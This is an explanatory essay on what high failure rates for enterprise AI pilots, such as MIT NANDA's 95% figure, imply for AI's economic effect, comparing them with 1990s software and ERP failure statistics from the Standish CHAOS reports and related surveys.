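# What High Enterprise Failure Rates for New Technology Reveal About AI's Economic Trajectory

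## Two opposite conclusions drawn from the same failure figures

The failure rate of a business technology is the share of attempts to use it that miss a stated standard, such as a rise in profit. The best-known failure rate for artificial intelligence (AI) dates from 18 August 2025, when Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report*, a *Fortune* magazine article, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. (Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or computer code on request.) The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. On 19 August, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 3.5% and shares in the software company Palantir fell nearly 10%. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*, attributed the fall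 partly to the report and partly to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had suggested that investors might be in a bubble.

Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, writes that investors took the figure as an indictment of AI as a whole. Earlier surveys with similar results had not hurt share prices, including one from 2023 in which the consulting firm Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. More than a year after the MIT report, Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, still expected people to quote the 95% figure in budget meetings and to change decisions because of it.

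A pilot is a small trial that a company runs before deciding whether to adopt a technology. Deployment means using the technology in the company's real operations. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), a Stanford study of 51 successful AI projects, describes a logistics company that receives more than 100,000 repair invoices a year and had seven full-time employees processing them. A pilot could have had an AI system read one month's invoices while the employees carried on as before. In the actual deployment, the system reads invoices as they come in and enters the data into the company's financial system. The study included only projects that were running in real workflows, that staff had relied on for at least three months, and that had a measured benefit.

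Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* reports that, in the NANDA data, 60% of organisations had evaluated specialised AI systems, 20% had piloted one and 5% had one in production. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) divides the 5% by the 20% to get a success rate of one in four among companies that ran a pilot. Many people have nevertheless reasoned from the 95% failure figure, and they have reached opposite conclusions.

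### The argument from failure

People who expect AI to matter little for the economy reason roughly like this:

1. Most AI deployments fail.
2. A failed deployment creates no economic value.
3. A technology that fails at most companies early on will go on failing at most companies.
4. Therefore AI's effect on output and jobs will be small.

Few writers spell out all four lines, but Storm (2025), an economist at Delft University of Technology, comes close in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*. He sets the 95% figure beside other NANDA findings: only 5% of enterprises had AI tools working at scale, seven of nine sectors showed no real structural change, and layoffs were limited. He also cites a Danish study of 25,000 workers by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in which AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. Storm concludes that generative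 AI is nowhere near taking everyone's job.

Storm also expects the failures to last because he thinks large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have peaked, and that more chips and data centres will bring rapidly diminishing returns. If he is right, companies that failed with the models of 2025 can't expect much better ones. He was judging the models available that summer, including GPT-5. Wiblin points out that the pilots mostly ran on even older models, from 2024, which he considers hopeless compared with what companies could buy by February 2026. Anyone who expects early failures to persist must therefore expect them to do so despite improvements of that size.

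Without the claim about persistence, the argument supports a conclusion only about the present, which is how JP Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, uses it. Landymore's *AI Completely Failing to Boost Productivity, Says Top Analyst* reports an interview in which Gownder cites the 95% figure as further evidence that large numbers of people are not losing their jobs to AI "right now". Yet Forrester, which accepts that generative AI has not yet improved companies' profits, predicts in *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* that AI and other automation will eliminate 10.4 million American jobs by the end of the decade.

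Company executives also distinguish between AI's effects so far and those they expect. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90% of the firms reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives forecast a 1.4% rise in productivity and a 0.7% cut in employment. A defender of the argument from failure could accept changes this small, but the executives do expect some change.

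The premise that failure means no value treats a company's verdict on a project as a fact about the economy. NANDA counted a specialised AI tool as a success if users or executives said that it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity, profit and loss (the company's revenue, costs and profit), or both. Goedecke's *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?* quotes this definition and the report's admission that its figures came from interviews, not official company reporting. The count covered only tools built for a specific task, so it excluded gains such as those of a lawyer who drafts letters faster with a personal ChatGPT account. Workers at over 90% of the companies told NANDA that they regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. NANDA thought that general-purpose tools mainly raised individual productivity and did not change profits. Wiblin finds this odd,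 since a competently managed company whose staff each get more done should be able to sell more or hire less. Anyone defending the premise has to agree with NANDA on this point and argue something similar about projects that merely broke even or ran late.

### The argument from precedent

The usual reply appeals to the business software of the 1990s, and above all to enterprise resource planning (ERP). An ERP system is packaged software that runs a company's finance, purchasing, production and personnel records on one shared database. When a warehouse worker records a delivery, for example, the accounts department can see at once that a bill is due, and nobody types the order in again. The reply goes:

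1. Business software in the 1990s failed about as often as AI does now.
2. That software went on to cause a surge in productivity.
3. AI resembles it in the ways that matter.
4. Therefore a high failure rate is no reason to expect AI's effect to be small.

*The MIT report on enterprise GenAI adoption is a nothing burger*, a newsletter from Moative, which sells AI services, explicitly compares AI's failure rate with the alarming early years of ERP and with a study in which only about 16% of information technology (IT) projects succeeded in 1994. That figure covers IT projects in general, so it is indirect evidence about ERP.

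The "surge" in the second line refers to productivity in national statistics, which economists measure in two main ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker when hours data are unavailable. A bakery that makes 2,000 loaves in 200 hours has a labour productivity of ten loaves an hour. If it buys another oven and makes 2,400 loaves in the same hours, its labour productivity rises by 20%, to twelve loaves an hour.

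Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined, so it takes account of the oven too. Economists usually estimate its growth by subtracting the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share of income:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

Suppose the new oven raises the bakery's capital by 30% and capital earns a third of the income. TFP growth is then 20% − 0 − 10% = 10%. The oven accounts for half of the improvement, and the rest comes from something else, perhaps better-organised shifts. The distinction matters for any claim that software "caused" a surge, because companies can raise labour productivity simply by buying a lot of equipment.

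In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Output per worker had by then stagnated for more than a decade despite the spread of computers, which economists came to call the productivity paradox (Cassidy, 2025). American productivity growth then picked up in the second half of the 1990s and stayed higher into the 2000s. People who argue from precedent think the executives who now report no effect from AI are in roughly the same position as Solow in 1987, before the gains appeared.

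Whether AI is like that software "in the ways that matter" depends on whether it is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity, the standard example, lit streets, then drove factory machinery, and made the refrigerator and the radio possible. Pereira and colleagues class AI as a general-purpose technology and say that such technologies require heavy spending on redesigned processes, training and reorganisation. If they are right, a company's first attempt may fail because it has not yet done this work, and a later attempt may succeed with much the same technology. In 61% of the successful projects they studied, the company had already failed with AI at least once. Because they selected projects that had succeeded, this figure shows that companies can recover from a failure, but not how many do.

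### A weak form and a strong form

People cite precedent for two different claims. The weaker is that a technology can have a high failure rate and still have a large effect eventually. The stronger is that the high failure rate is itself a sign that a large effect is coming.

Goedecke defends the weak form. He looks for the base rate at which ordinary corporate IT projects fail, and finds surveys with figures from 61% to 98%, depending on the definition and the size of the project. He argues that AI projects belong with the hard ones. Companies had had useful models for at most three years, and probably closer to eighteen months, while the average private-sector IT project takes 2.4 years. The industry also had not settled on how to build even a chatbot. He observes that nobody dismisses databases as hype when a database project fails. Goedecke expects AI to matter about as much as the railways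 or the internet, and also thinks there is a bubble, but he does not derive either view from the failure rate.

The claim that failure is "no reason" to expect a small effect needs more support than the fact that failure is compatible with a large one. A heavy smoker can live to ninety, but smoking is still a reason to expect an earlier death. The base rate is meant to provide that support. If projects fail about as often with technologies that later pay off as with technologies that never do, a high failure rate is not evidence either way. Someone can accept all of this and still expect little from AI for other reasons, such as Storm's view that the models have peaked.

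Vota (2025), in *Great News! MIT Says 95% Of All Corporate Generative AI Pilots Fail*, goes much further and calls the failures "real-time proof of generative AI's revolutionary potential". He points to the railway companies of the 1840s and the internet companies of the late 1990s, most of which collapsed but left behind track and fibre-optic cable that later businesses used. He argues that AI affects every business process at once, so companies are running thousands of experiments in parallel, most of which are bound to fail. Rasmus, writing on the site Serious Insights, similarly says that AI adoption that looks like failure today is "more likely sowing the seeds of transformation".

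One technology that failed often and then changed the economy is enough to support the weak form. The strong form requires high failure rates to be more common among technologies that turn out to matter than among those that do not, so establishing it would require counting the technologies that failed early and then disappeared.

### One technology, three verdicts

Both arguments move between projects, companies and the whole economy, and the same technology can look like a failure at one level and a success at another. In a hypothetical economy, 100 firms each produce $100 million of output a year, for a total of $10 billion. Each firm tries ten AI projects, and each project takes staff time that would otherwise have produced $100,000 of output, so the projects cost each firm $1 million in lost output.

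Of the 1,000 projects, 950 produce nothing. The other 50, concentrated in 20 firms, each add $4 million of output in the year. A survey of projects would find a 95% failure rate, and a survey of firms would find that 80 out of 100 had lost money on AI. But the successes bring in $200 million and all the projects together cost $100 million, so the economy's output rises by $100 million, or 1%. That is a lot for one technology in a country where productivity normally grows by one or two per cent a year.

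Suppose the other assumptions stay the same, but the successful projects are better advertising tools and the extra $4 million from each is sales taken from the 80 other firms.

| | Successes create new output | Successes take sales from rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that fail | 95% | 95% |
| Average result at the 20 successful firms | +$9 million | +$9 million |
| Average result at the other 80 firms | −$1 million | −$3.5 million |
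| Change in the economy's output | +$100 million (+1%) | −$100 million (−1%) |

The two columns have the same failure rate and the same accounts for the 20 successful firms, yet the economy grows in one and shrinks in the other. Working out the national result from the failure rate also requires knowing how large the successes are and whether they add to output or only shift it between firms.

The example holds working hours fixed, so any gain appears as extra output. The 20 firms could instead have kept output the same and employed fewer people, and the project failure rate would still have been 95%.

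## What a failure rate counts

Counting 950 failures among 1,000 projects requires one definition of failure, applied to all 1,000. Surveys of real projects rarely start with one. *Beyond the One-Dimensional Construct of Failure* (Saxena, Dempsey and McDonagh, 2016) takes up American civil engineers' description of failure as "an unacceptable difference between expected and observed performance". On this view, failure depends on what someone expected and how much of a shortfall they will accept. Everyone would call a collapsed bridge a failure, but people may disagree about a payroll system that arrives four months late and then runs for fifteen years.

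To turn such judgements into a percentage, a researcher has to choose a standard, a unit, a sample and a date. The standard is the line between success and failure. A researcher may count only cancelled projects as failures, or also count projects that were late, went unused, fell below expectations or had no visible effect on the company's profit. The unit can be a project, a company or a dollar. The sample is the set of cases the researcher hears about, and the date is when the researcher asks.

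### Four types of failure

The usual classification of standards for computer systems comes from Lyytinen and Hirschheim, in *Information System's Failures* (1987), a survey of the research up to that time. Suppose a hospital orders a system for booking appointments. It could fail in any of these ways:

- Correspondence failure: the system does not meet its design objectives. The hospital asked for text-message reminders and the software cannot send them.
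- Process failure: the developers never produce a working system, or they produce one late or over budget.
- Interaction failure: the users avoid the system or dislike it. The receptionists go on using a paper diary.
- Expectation failure: the system does not do what some group with a stake in it hoped for. The managers wanted fewer missed appointments, and patients miss as many as before.

A system can fail in one of these ways but not the other three. For instance, the software might arrive a year late and then do everything the hospital wanted.

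Chris Sauer, an information systems researcher, complained in 1993 that expectation failure could cover any shortcoming. He counted a system as failed only when people were so dissatisfied that it no longer had enough support to continue. Under this narrow definition, a system can fail years after go-live, the date it starts running real operations. Saxena and colleagues cite a much broader definition from 2009, which counts a project as failed unless it keeps to its cost, schedule and planned functions, satisfies all its stakeholders, and wins over its users. Each added condition gives a project another way to fail, so broader definitions produce higher failure rates.

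Many AI surveys count a project as a failure if it has no visible effect on profit and loss. This is a kind of expectation failure, in which the project falls short of what the finance director expected. The standard can be very strict, since a booking system that saves each receptionist half an hour a day may never show up in the hospital's accounts.

### One portfolio of 20 projects

A hypothetical company starts 20 software projects in the same year. It cancels four and finishes 16. Ten of the 16 come in late or over budget, and one of the other six lacks some of the planned features. Staff barely use three of the finished systems. The managers who asked for the systems are disappointed with eight, including those three. Only three systems change the company's profit enough for the accountants to notice. Two of these came in late, and the third met every standard.

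| What counts as failure, besides cancellation | Projects that fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4 | 20% |
| Staff barely use the system | 7 | 35% |
| Managers are disappointed | 12 | 60% |
| Late or over budget | 14 | 70% |
| Late, over budget or short of features | 15 | 75% |
| No visible effect on profit | 17 | 85% |
| Any of the above | 19 | 95% |

The company could truthfully announce a success rate of 80% or 5%. The projects that count as failures also differ from row to row. Two of the three systems that raised profits fail the test of time and budget.

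The failure rate also depends on the unit counted. Suppose two of the projects had budgets of $11 million each and the other 18 had budgets of $1 million each. If the company cancelled both large projects and two small ones, the cancellations would cover 20% of its projects but 60% of its budget ($24 million out of $40 million). A survey of companies would count this company once, as a failure if the question was whether it had cancelled any project, or as a success if the question was whether any project had paid off.

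The measurement date matters most for profit. If four more of the finished systems become profitable after three years, perhaps because staff have learned to work with them, the failure rate in the profit row drops from 85% to 65%. The sample also matters. A researcher might ask the head of IT to describe one project instead of looking at all 20, and the head of IT will probably remember an $11 million cancellation.

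### The CHAOS report of 1994

The most quoted failure figures for software come from the Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1995), which reports a 1994 survey. Standish is a research company that also sells advice on how to run software projects. The survey's 365 respondents were IT executives who together accounted for 8,380 applications. Even the "small" companies in the survey had revenues of at least $100 million a year.

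Standish found that 16.2% of projects were successful and 52.7% were "challenged". Companies had cancelled the remaining 31.1%, which Standish called "impaired". Large companies had the lowest success rate, at 9%, compared with 28% for small ones. This study is the source of the 16% that Moative's newsletter compared with AI's failure rate.

People usually calculate a failure rate from the report by adding the challenged and cancelled projects, which gives 84%. Saxena and colleagues ask whether the challenged projects should count as failures, since they were finished and running. If only cancelled projects count, the rate is 31%.

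A more basic problem is that the definitions don't cover every project. Standish defined a successful project as one completed "on-time and on-budget, with all features and functions as initially specified". It defined a challenged project as one that works but has exceeded both its budget and its schedule "and offers fewer features and functions than originally specified". A project can meet or miss each of three conditions (time, budget and features), which makes eight possible combinations. A successful project meets all three, and a challenged project, read literally, misses all three. The other six combinations have no category. For example, a project that finished on time and on budget but lacked one minor report was not successful, challenged or cancelled.

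Standish's three percentages add up to 100%, so it must have counted such projects in one of the three categories. Jørgensen and Moløkken (2006), in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, guess that it called them challenged, and that the "and" in the definition should have been an "or". The Standish Group's figures support this guess. In its breakdown of the features that challenged projects delivered, 7.3% of responses are for projects that delivered all of them, which the written definition excludes. On that reading, though, "challenged" covers everything from a project that finished a week late to one that cost five times its budget and delivered a quarter of what the company ordered.

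### A cost overrun of 89% or 189%

The size of the overruns is even less certain. Standish wrote that 52.7% of projects "will cost 189% of their original estimates". A project estimated at $1 million would then cost $1.89 million, an overrun of 89%. But elsewhere Standish and many others refer to an overrun of 189%, which would bring the cost to $2.89 million.

Jørgensen and Moløkken took a random sample of 50 web documents that quoted the figure. Half described it as a 189% overrun, 40% as 189% of the original estimate, and 10% as an 89% overrun. Jørgensen and Moløkken also describe a project with a 146% cost overrun. The report on its performance described this as not so bad, because the industry average was 189%. If the true average was an 89% overrun, the project had done much worse than average.

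Standish also published the distribution of the overruns, and Jørgensen and Moløkken calculate from it an average close to 89%. The reported overrun was less than 20% in about 15.5% of responses, 21–50% in 31.5%, 51–100% in 29.6%, 101–200% in 10.2%, 201–400% in 8.8%, and over 400% in 4.4%. Multiplying the middle of each band by its share, and counting the top band as exactly 400%, gives a similar average of about 94%. An average of 189% is barely possible, because even if every other project were at the top of its band, the worst 4.4% would need to have overrun by more than 1,900% on average.

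The confusion may come from the original text, where Standish seems to have used "overrun" to mean total cost. Standish wrote that almost a third of the troubled projects had "cost overruns of 150 to 200%", but its table puts 29.6% of them in the band from 51% to 100%. A project with an overrun in that band costs 151% to 200% of its estimate.

The Standish Group nevertheless adopted the higher reading. Its 2001 report *Extreme Chaos* gives the 1994 average as 189% "over the original cost estimates" and compares it with 45% in 2000. By those figures, overruns fell by about three quarters in six years, whereas the drop from 89% would have been about half.

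Even 89% is far above what other researchers found. Jørgensen and Moløkken list three earlier surveys, from 1984, 1988 and 1992, with typical overruns of 34%, 33% and 33%. The comparison isn't exact, because those surveys included successful projects and Standish's average left them out. Successful projects made up 16% of Standish's sample, and including them with zero overrun would lower the average to about 75%, still more than twice the earlier figures.

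### Failure stories and business secrets

One possible explanation is that Standish heard about unusually bad projects. Jørgensen and Moløkken found that a later edition of Standish's research described how it had collected the 1994 data. Standish had contacted a random sample of top IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories". A random sample of executives does not give a random sample of projects if the executives pick out their disasters. The wording does not prove that they did. Standish reported on thousands of applications, which is more than anyone would tell as stories, and it never explained how the stories and the percentages were connected.

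The two researchers asked Standish how it had chosen its projects, and it replied that telling them would be like giving away its business for free. It had given them a similar refusal while they were preparing an earlier paper. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) reports that Standish called the details "business secrets". The researchers did find its questionnaire online, and it seemed to have no option for a project that came in under its estimate. The nearest answer was an overrun of less than 20%. If they read the form correctly, some projects that came in under their estimates were recorded as small overruns.

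Jørgensen and Moløkken complain that nobody outside Standish can check the 1994 figures without the data, and that researchers, themselves included, kept using them anyway. They acknowledge that they have not proved the figures wrong, which would also require the data.

### How a padded budget becomes a success

Even if Standish had disclosed everything and drawn a perfect sample, its success rate would still have depended on how companies make their forecasts. A project that costs $1 million fails the budget test if the company's forecast was 5% too low, at $950,000, but passes if the forecast was 100% too high, at $2 million.

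Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, tested how much this matters by applying Standish's definitions to 1,211 real projects with 5,457 forecasts. One organisation with accurate forecasts had a success rate of only 35% on cost and functionality combined. Another, which forecast badly and habitually padded its budgets, scored 67% on cost alone. The comparison is a little unfair to the first organisation, because adding a second condition can only lower a score.

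Their other result doesn't have this weakness. A software company in their data usually underestimated how long its projects would take, and by Standish's standard only 6% of them succeeded. Eveleens and Verhoef then reversed the bias, so that each forecast was as far above the actual duration as it had been below it. The success rate rose to 94%, although the projects took just as long and the forecasts were no more accurate.

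A low success rate may mean that managers are optimistic, or that they underestimate cost and time on purpose to get projects approved. Either habit costs money, but we can't tell from either whether the software was worth having. A company that sets a target success rate can also meet it without improving anything, by budgeting more money and time at the start.

Jim Johnson, the chairman of Standish, replied that readers should treat everything in the CHAOS reports as Standish's opinion and use it at their own risk. Eveleens and Verhoef had not seen that disclaimer in the reports.

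### Later surveys and a new definition of success

Standish repeated the survey about every two years. Between 1994 and 1996 the share of failed projects rose from 31% to 40%, while the average cost overrun fell from 189% to 142%. According to InfoQ, a software news site, Standish left the 1996 survey unpublished while it looked for an explanation. By 1998 the overrun had fallen to 69%. Jørgensen and Moløkken find it hard to believe that an industry could improve so much in two years. They suspect that the samples became more representative and relied less on failure stories.

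The figures below come from the 1994 survey and three later Standish Group publications: *CHAOS Summary 2009*, *The CHAOS Manifesto* (2011) and *CHAOS Report 2015*.

| Year of results | Successful | Challenged | Cancelled or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16% | 53% | 31% |
| 2000 | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| 2004 | 29% | 53% | 18% |
| 2008 | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| 2010 | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| 2015, "traditional" definition | 36% | 45% | 19% |
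| 2015, "modern" definition | 29% | 52% | 19% |

Even before the definition of success changed in 2015, the "traditional" definition had become looser than the one from 1994. A successful project had to finish within a "reasonable" estimated time and deliver "a good number" of the planned features, whereas the 1994 definition required all of them. Some projects rated "challenged" in 1994 would have been rated successful under the looser definition, which may explain part of the apparent rise in the success rate to more than double its 1994 level.

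The "modern" definition replaces the features requirement with customer satisfaction. Standish explained that many projects had met their targets for time, budget and features but left the customer unhappy, and that people were often happier with fewer features than they had ordered. Applied to the same projects, the new definition lowers the success rate from 36% to 29% for 2015 and from 39% to 29% for 2011. Standish also scored projects on six separate attributes, including time, budget, value and satisfaction. Over five years and more than 25,000 projects, between 40% and 62% passed each attribute taken alone, so the low overall rates come from requiring several at once.

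The mix of projects affects the failure rate even more than the definition does. By the modern standard, 61% of small projects succeeded and 7% failed. Among the largest, which Standish calls "grand", 6% succeeded and 43% failed. A survey with a larger share of big projects would show a higher failure rate even if projects of every size did as well as before.

People report much higher success rates when they can define success themselves. Ambysoft, a site on software methods, let survey respondents do this for agile projects, in which programmers build software in short cycles and show it to users as they go. The survey found success rates of 68.8% in government and 71.9% in business, while Standish's rate for agile projects between 2011 and 2015 was 39%. The samples differ, which may explain some of the gap of about 30 points, but probably not all of it.

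### The claim that 70% of organisational change fails

Many business books and consultants' presentations make the even broader claim that 70% of all attempts to change an organisation fail. New software usually requires such changes, so the figure often appears in discussions of technology too. Its history is easier to follow than that of the CHAOS figures, which rest on secret data, because it was not based on any data to begin with.

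StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?* traces the 70% figure to a 1993 book by Michael Hammer and James Champy. The book promoted reengineering, or redesigning a company's processes from scratch. Hammer and Champy gave what they called an "unscientific estimate" that 50% to 70% of organisations that tried this did not get the dramatic results they had intended. Two years later Hammer protested that people had distorted his remark, and wrote that there was "no inherent success or failure rate for reengineering".

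By then others were repeating the estimate in stronger forms. The consulting firm Bain, in *The User's Guide to Reengineering*, dropped the lower end of the range and attributed to Hammer the unqualified claim that 70% of reengineering efforts fail. An article in the magazine *strategy+business* later claimed studies had shown that 70% or more of these efforts "made things worse". That is a much stronger claim than Hammer and Champy's, because a company that hoped to halve its costs but cut them by a fifth has missed its dramatic result and is still better off than before.

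In 2000, Harvard Business School professors Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria extended the figure from reengineering to organizational change in general. They wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that "about 70% of all change initiatives fail", called this a "brutal fact", and gave no source.

Hughes, in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (2011), examined five published versions of the claim and found no valid and reliable evidence for any of them. Some authors gave no source, and others cited authors who had none. StrategyU retells one of the citation trails he followed, in which a 2008 Bain article leads back to a 2002 article that relies on Beer and Nohria.

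Hughes also doubted that anyone could measure such a rate. Companies run several changes at once, and in one survey 67% of managers agreed that these overlapped too much for anyone to evaluate them properly. People inside a company can also misjudge the result. A study of restructuring at 11 American hospitals found that employees might believe cost and quality had got worse when both had improved. The verdict also depends on when it is made. In 1984, two years after the management book *In Search of Excellence* came out, *BusinessWeek* declared that a third of the companies praised in the book were in trouble. In 2002 *Forbes* found that the book's companies had easily beaten the stock market.

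Hughes's review did not settle the matter. *Success and failure in organizational change* (Burnes and Jackson, 2011), published in the same journal that year, reported "substantial evidence" for the 70% rate. Ten years later, the editors of a special issue of *Human Relations* cited Hughes to support the claim that large changes tend to fail. Hughes writes in *Reflections* (2022) that he asked for a correction and the journal refused.

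Cândido and Santos (2015), in *Strategy implementation*, collected published failure rates for new business strategies and found figures from 7% to 90%. The estimates differed in whether they counted single projects or company-wide programmes, and in whether they relied on managers' opinions or financial results. Most of the higher estimates came from consulting firms, which can use high failure rates to sell their services. Cândido and Santos sent more than 45 emails in search of the original studies, mostly without success. They concluded that the true rate is still unknown, though they think it is higher than it should be and has probably fallen over time.

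Consulting firms have since run real surveys, and some of the results are close to the old guess. In a 2021 McKinsey survey cited by StrategyU, less than a third of respondents said their company's transformation had both improved performance and sustained the improvement. Bain, which counted a transformation as a success only if it achieved everything the company had originally hoped for, found a success rate of 12%. Prosci, which sells training in change management, found a success rate of 88% among projects with excellent change management. McKinsey's result supports a failure rate of about 70% by one demanding standard, as judged by respondents, but it doesn't support the sentence Beer and Nohria wrote.

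### What is known about overruns and cancellations

Software projects in the 1980s and 1990s still often went badly. In the surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed, 60% to 80% of projects finished late or over budget, and the average overrun was probably between 30% and 40%. In the 1988 survey, only 4% of 191 organisations had never had a cost overrun. These surveys have faults too. None ensured a random sample, and in those that published a response rate, between 22.5% and 51.4% of the people contacted replied. Managers may also have played down their overruns, in which case the true figures were higher.

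Most of the late software still seems to have been useful. In the 1984 survey, managers reported that 72% of users were satisfied or very satisfied with what the system could do, although 61% of projects had gone over budget. The 72% may be too high because managers answered for the users.

There is less evidence on cancellations. The California Department of Motor Vehicles spent $45 million on a new licensing system before abandoning it in 1993, and a $165 million reservation system for hotels and rental cars collapsed at about the same time. Such cases show how expensive a cancellation could be, but not how often companies cancelled projects. Most people rely on Standish for the cancellation rate, which it put at 31% in 1994, 40% in 1996 and between 15% and 24% from 2000 to 2008. The sampling problems apply to all of these figures, so it is unclear whether companies in the mid-1990s abandoned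 one project in three or one in six.

The CHAOS figure of 84% and NANDA's 95% measure different things, although they look close enough to support the first step of the argument from precedent. A system that was delivered three months late and then doubled a company's profits would count towards the 84% but would be a success by NANDA's standard. Failure figures for ERP commonly range from 50% to 90%, and Saxena and colleagues traced the highest of them to a personal estimate by the chairman of Standish.

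## Enterprise software in the 1990s: reported failure and measured results

Before ERP, large companies ran dozens of separate programs written or bought at different times. Boeing had 14 systems for listing the parts of its products and 30 for controlling its shop floors. Staff entered the same facts into several systems, and the copies often didn't match (Markus and Tanis, 2000, *The Enterprise System Experience*).

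An ERP package replaced many of these programs. By 1998 about 40% of companies with annual revenues above $1 billion had installed one. Some companies wanted to hold less stock or answer customers faster. Others mainly wanted to replace old programs that stored the year as two digits and might go wrong on 1 January 2000 (the Y2K problem).

### What an installation involved

The software came ready-made, but each company had to configure it by choosing modules, such as finance or manufacturing, and filling in tables that described its products, customers and procedures. The company also had to transfer its old data, connect the software to any programs it was keeping, test everything and train its staff.

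Changing how people worked was often harder. Vendors built their packages around what they considered the best way to run a business, and altering the software made later upgrades more difficult. A traditional aerospace company, for instance, might have separate departments for contracts, project accounts, project management and cost estimates, but the aerospace package from the vendor Baan required a single team to do all four. Allied Waste, a rubbish-collection company, abandoned its system from SAP, the largest ERP vendor. Its chief executive complained that SAP expected customers to change their business to suit the software.

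*Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) puts the total cost of a typical installation at about $15 million. Around 60% of a project's cost went to consultants, 16% to software licences, 14% to hardware, and 10% to training and other internal staff costs. At those proportions, the software cost about $2.4 million.

On average, installation took 21 months and benefits began after 31 months. Anyone who assessed a typical project after two years would have found a finished system that had cost $15 million and had not yet produced benefits.

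### Hershey's 1999 launch

The best-known ERP failure is the chocolate maker Hershey's. According to *Enterprise Resource Planning* (2001), a student paper that draws on the trade press, Hershey spent $112 million and compressed a four-year project into 30 months. It started using the system in July 1999, shortly before its Halloween rush, and installed two other software packages at the same time. Orders got stuck in the system, and deliveries arrived late or incomplete.

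In a letter to stockholders the following March, Hershey (2000) blamed the new system for problems with customer service, warehousing and orders, which a shortage of shipping capacity had made worse. Sales and earnings for 1999 fell well short of the company's expectations.

A year later, Hershey reported that it had fixed the remaining faults in early 2000 and that the system had performed well throughout the next peak season, from July to October. Hershey never recovered the sales it lost in 1999, but someone compiling a failure rate would have had to classify the project differently in 2000 than in 1999.

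Other companies did not recover. FoxMeyer, a drug distributor with $7 billion in sales, went bankrupt and sued SAP, claiming that SAP's software was one of the reasons. Hitt and colleagues also mention Geneva Steel, which declared bankruptcy the day after its $8 million SAP system went live. That is a weak example of software failure, because the company's financial problems probably began before the system went live.

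### Where the ERP failure figures came from

Cases like these made high failure rates easy to believe. Saxena and colleagues traced nearly all the failure rates that researchers quote to a few publications from around 2000.

| Failure rate | Origin | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Personal estimate by Jim Johnson of Standish in a 1998 *Fortune* article | Late or over budget |
| 90% or 35% | Magazine article from 2000 that cites Standish | Late, over budget or cancelled (90%); cancelled only (35%) |
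| 67% | Boston Consulting Group interviews with over 100 executives | Any verdict less than "positive" |
| 51% | Survey by the consulting firm Robbins-Gioia, 2001 | Respondents considered the project unsuccessful |
| 50–75% and 40–60% | Two publications on ERP | Apparently guesses |

The *Fortune* article also cited a 1996 Standish study. Discussing that study, Johnson said that technology projects costing over $10 million had practically no chance of finishing on time and on budget. A typical ERP project cost more than that, so his estimate may reflect little more than project size.

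The magazine article reported that 10% of ERP projects finished on time and within budget, 55% finished late or over budget, and companies cancelled 35%. It did not identify the Standish report or the year of the data. If these figures are right, most of the 90% of projects that did not finish on time and within budget still ended with a working system.

Boston Consulting Group interviewed executives who had been responsible for enterprise software in North America between 1996 and 1999. A third gave a positive verdict, saying that the project had created enough value to justify the effort, had met its objectives, schedule and budget, and had produced a tangible financial gain. The "failure rate" was the other 67%. Some of those projects had wasted large sums, but the 67% also included neutral executives, such as one who thought the system was acceptable and the benefits unclear.

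The Robbins-Gioia figure is harder to interpret. Only 36% of the companies surveyed had ERP or were installing it, so 51% of all the companies could not have been judging their own ERP projects. If the 51% refers only to companies with ERP projects, about 18% of all the companies surveyed (51% of 36%) were unhappy with theirs, and some of those were still installing it.

Saxena and colleagues also ask how a product with such high failure rates could have a growing market, estimated at $24.5 billion in 2012. The market grew partly because many of the "failures" were late but usable systems. Sales don't prove value, though. Many companies bought ERP in a hurry because of Y2K, and once a company ran on a vendor's package, it depended on that vendor for upgrades. The Y2K rush may also have made the failure rates of the late 1990s unusually high.

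### Three phases of success

Most of these figures assume that a project has one result. Markus, Axline and colleagues (2000), in *Learning from adopters' experiences with ERP*, divided a company's experience into three phases and judged each separately:

- Project phase: the company sets up the software and switches it on. Success means keeping to the budget and schedule and delivering the planned functions.
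- Shakedown phase: the company gets from go-live to normal operation. Success means that performance drops only a little, recovers quickly and causes few problems for customers and suppliers.
- Onward and upward phase: the company uses the system in its everyday business. Success means achieving the intended results, such as smaller stocks, and then improving on them.

The researchers studied 16 companies in North America and Europe, five through site visits and 11 through interviews. An ERP vendor sponsored the research, and all 16 companies used its software. Because the researchers looked for companies that had run into trouble, they could examine whether a company that fails in one phase may succeed in another, but not how often ERP succeeds overall.

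One company, identified as Company E, finished its project on time, within budget and with everything it had planned, but its performance fell after the system went live. Company N's project was also acceptable, but the new system disrupted its business so badly that it never returned to normal operation and permanently lost business.

Company S, by contrast, finished far behind schedule and installed only 15% of its planned functions, yet it reported the large reductions in inventory that it had wanted. Company T also cut back its plans, but it ended up with more staff when it had expected to need fewer.

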